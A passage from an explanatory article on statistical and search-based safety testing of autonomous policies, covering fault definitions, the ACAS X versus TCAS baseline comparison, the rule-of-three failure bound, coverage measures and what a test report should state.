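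The speed also depends on the problem. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) constructs a task on which TarjanSafe has to follow every path separately. With 30 layers, the task has only 62 states but more than a billion paths. The paper's new algorithm, iPI, starts with a policy and changes it only where it finds unsafe states. It performed about as well as TarjanSafe on the earlier benchmarks and scaled exponentially better on a version of the game Flappy Bird.

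All these algorithms need a list of the possible outcomes of each action, which a detailed driving simulator doesn't provide. A tester can still load a state from shortly before the failure and search for another policy. If the search finds one that avoids failure in many different continuations, the original failure was probably avoidable. If it finds none, the failure may still have been avoidable.

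An engineer can use the faults to improve the policy. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, extends the work from detecting faults to fixing them in policies built from decision trees.

### When outcomes differ in probability

Ignoring probabilities can lead a tester to blame a policy for a negligible risk and to overlook a serious one. For example, suppose a truck is standing four cells from the end of a line. At each step it can change its speed by one, and it then moves as many cells as its speed. Its brakes fail one time in 1,000, leaving its speed unchanged. In the worst case they fail every time, so no policy can guarantee the safety of a moving truck. A tester who ignores probabilities must therefore count setting off as a fault and cannot count any later decision as one.

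| Decision | Probability of driving past the end if the truck then brakes | A fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Set off at speed 1 | 0.000000000001 | yes |
| Accelerate to speed 2 at the next step | 0.002 | no |

After setting off, the truck passes the end only if its brakes fail four times in a row, whereas one failure is enough after it accelerates. Under the definition, the harmless decision to set off is a fault, but the decision to accelerate is not, even though it is two billion times as dangerous.

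With a likelihood model, the tester could instead compare the probability of failure after the policy's action with the probability after the best alternative. If the limit on the increase were one in a million, the tester would flag the acceleration but accept setting off. In the robot example, advancing from cell 3 with the walker one step away adds a risk of 0.1, so the tester would flag it under either approach. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, similarly extends an existing verification method from systems with unspecified probabilities to probabilistic ones.

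Setting any such limit means judging how much risk the task is worth. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) questions the use of blame more generally, on the grounds that excluding situations in which a self-driving car is not at fault involves "logical inconsistency" and a "subjective assignment of fault".

The worst-case definition works best when every outcome it considers is plausible. If the walker is assumed to be able to run, advancing from cell 3 becomes a fault even when the walker is two steps from the line. If no real person moves that fast, repairing that fault would slow the robot down needlessly.

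### Comparing with a baseline system

A tester who can't calculate whether a failure was avoidable can run another system through the same situation. If the other system stays safe, the failure was avoidable, at least for that sequence of events. If it also fails, the failure may still have been avoidable, because a third system might have succeeded.

Lee and colleagues built this comparison into the reward for their parallel simulations of the collision avoidance software ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS. Let d₁ be the miss distance with the tested system and d₂ the miss distance with the baseline. The table shows the reward at the end of a run, to which the search adds the log-likelihoods from both simulators.

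| Tested system | Baseline | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| fails | safe | R_E + d₂ |
| safe | safe | d₂ − d₁ |
| fails | fails | 0 |
| safe | fails | −R_E − d₁ |

The bonus R_E has to be large here too. In one encounter, for example, the aircraft might pass 600 feet apart with the tested system and 5,000 feet apart with the baseline. Nothing has failed, but the reward is 4,400. In another, the tested system might have a near collision while the baseline keeps the aircraft 800 feet apart, for a reward of R_E + 800. Ignoring likelihood, the harmless encounter scores higher unless R_E is above 3,600. Capping d₂ at a comfortable distance would also solve the problem.

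The researchers searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction, with 3,000 runs per encounter. They kept the ten best paths from each encounter, for a total of 27,000 paths per direction.

| | ACAS X tested against TCAS | TCAS tested against ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Returned paths with a near collision | 28 | 39 |
| Encounters they came from | 10 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues found the 39% difference reassuring because ordinary random simulation also favours ACAS X. But paths from the same encounter are often variations of one event, so it is better to compare the number of encounters. If both kinds of failure were equally easy to find, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would happen by chance about one time in 20.

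The counts also don't measure how much safer ACAS X is. They leave out encounters in which both systems fail, and they depend on how well the search works against each system. In random simulation, the reduction in near collisions ranged from 17% to 54% across three sets of encounters, so even a direct estimate depends heavily on which encounters are simulated.

Some of the difference in outcome may also come from the simulated pilots, who may turn differently once the two systems give different instructions.

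The individual failures were more informative than the totals. ACAS X tends to alert pilots later, which cuts unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one case, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and ACAS X's instruction to level off came too late. In the same encounter, TCAS warned both aircraft earlier and kept them apart. TCAS did worse in other encounters, where it sometimes reversed its instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude. The pilots reacted late, so the aircraft crossed again.

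### When the search finds nothing

An adversarial search that finds no failure doesn't provide a failure rate, even after thousands of runs. Its runs don't follow the likelihood model, and each one depends on the results of earlier ones. If the search settles on run B, in which the robot stops in front of the walker, and repeats it 1,000 times in a deterministic simulator, the tester learns no more than from running it once.

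Independent random runs do support a conclusion. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n such runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This upper bound has 95% confidence. If the true failure probability were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would produce no failures. The self-driving truck in the earlier comparison had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs, so the upper bound on its collision probability in that scenario is about 0.15%, or one in 670 runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a collision. A single failure among the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

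In the robot example, the true probability is 0.0195, and a tester who makes 50 random runs has a 37% chance of seeing no collision. The bound would then be 6%, which is correct but three times the true value. Reporting "no collisions in 50 runs" without the bound would make the robot seem much safer.

Corso and colleagues describe a Bayesian alternative, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure probability p and updates it after each run. If the tester starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, n runs without a failure give a 95% probability that p is below about 3/(n + 1), which is close to the non-Bayesian bound of 3/n. Starting with a belief that p is low can lower the bound, whether that belief comes from good evidence in earlier tests or from overoptimism.

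Doctors know the formula as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that drug regulators require it when a particular side effect has not appeared in trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such results to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

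These questions matter just as much in simulation. Giamattei and colleagues compared two collision detectors, and one recorded only about 27% as many violations as the other. If a detector catches only 27% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to about 11/n. A four-second run also can't rule out a failure in the fifth second.

The bound applies only to the policy, likelihood model and test actions used in the runs. If engineers change the weights to repair a failure, the count starts again from zero. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an Android app that fails when the battery is low. If a testing program can't simulate a low battery, its statistical guarantee doesn't cover that fault.

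Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed when failures are rare, but the 3/n bound doesn't apply to runs from its altered distribution. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, none of the five search settings found an unsafe run in the block-stacking puzzles, with 1,000 attempts per setting on each problem. One setting chose every outcome uniformly at random, so its results support a bound of about 0.3% for each problem under that distribution. The other four steered toward danger, so their results don't support a bound, though it is still mildly encouraging that they found no unsafe runs.

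For a very small system, a model checker can calculate probabilities without sampling. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) did this for an agent that crosses a grid of 36 cells while an adversary tries to collide with it. But the model's states record only the agent's position, so the checker could calculate the probability of reaching the goal but not of a collision.

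### What coverage adds

*Coverage* measures how much of the space of possible tests a search has explored. Unlike a list of failures or a failure rate, it can show that a search missed part of that space.

Corso and colleagues describe two common measures of coverage. *Dispersion* is the radius of the largest region without a test. *Star discrepancy* is the largest difference between the share of tests in a region and that region's share of the space. Suppose a pedestrian can start anywhere from 0 to 4 metres from the road, and a search tried 0, 1 and 1.5 metres. The point furthest from any test is at 4 metres, so the dispersion is 2.5 metres. All the tests lie in the first 37.5% of the range, so the star discrepancy is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. Testing larger distances would reduce both values.

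To turn dispersion into a percentage, the tester can place a grid over the space and average the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, capping each distance at the grid spacing. In this example, coverage is 50% with grid points every metre, but the same tests give 58% with points every two metres, so a coverage percentage is meaningless unless the grid is also stated.

Long runs have too many possible sequences of test actions to cover, so testers often measure the share of states visited instead. But many states may be unreachable. In the robot example, five cells and seven walker distances make 35 combinations, of which only 22 can occur within four steps, so a tester who waited for 90% coverage would never finish. Corso and colleagues therefore describe a rule that ends the test when new runs barely increase coverage.

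The growth rule saves time, but it doesn't show that the policy is safe. Of the robot's 22 reachable states, 21 are safe, and a search could visit all 21 without a collision. It would then have covered 95% of the reachable states but missed the only unsafe one. Further safe runs would add no new states, so a tester following the rule would stop.

*STADS* (2018), a framework for software testing, treats coverage as a problem of discovering species. It estimates the probability that the next test will show a new kind of behaviour. If no test has failed so far, any failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so this probability is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test fails. In one testing campaign, the estimate after 100 hours was about one in 50 million.

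A common way to estimate this probability is to divide the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 12 behaviours each appeared once in 10,000 random runs, the next run would have about a 0.12% chance of producing a new behaviour. If none of those runs failed, the 3/n bound is tighter, at 0.03%. The estimate is still useful because it shows that the policy has behaviours that have not yet appeared in testing.

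### What a report should state

Without the test conditions, "no collisions in 300 runs" could describe almost any level of safety. Suppose engineers have changed the robot so that it also waits when the walker is one step from the line. A useful report would read: "The repaired robot started in cell 0 with the walker two steps from the line. It had no collisions in 300 independent runs of four steps, in which the walker waited with probability 0.8 and moved in each direction with probability 0.1. With 95% confidence, the collision probability per run is below 1%. The test did not include walkers who run."

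A full report needs the following information.

| What to state | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the policy and simulator, and the share of replays in which each failure recurred | Whether the failures still exist and can be studied |
| The safety specification, its exceptions and the method of detecting violations | Which collisions a "safe" run may contain |
| Test actions, step length and maximum run length | Which failures the search could never produce |
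| Initial states and likelihood model, with the data behind them | Which real situations a probability describes |
| Search method, reward, number of attempts and total computing time | How hard the search tried |
| Number of distinct faults, and of avoidable, unavoidable and undecided failures | How much there is to repair |
| Number of independent random runs and the failures among them | How often the policy fails |
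| Share of deliberately planted faults that the search found | How much weight an empty list deserves |
| How often the policy completed its task | Whether it is safe only because it does very little |

The last item is easy to leave out. In the grid experiment by Nouwou Mindom and colleagues, one change to the agent's learning algorithm reduced its collision rate to zero by the end of training. According to the model checker, the same agent had zero probability of reaching its goal.
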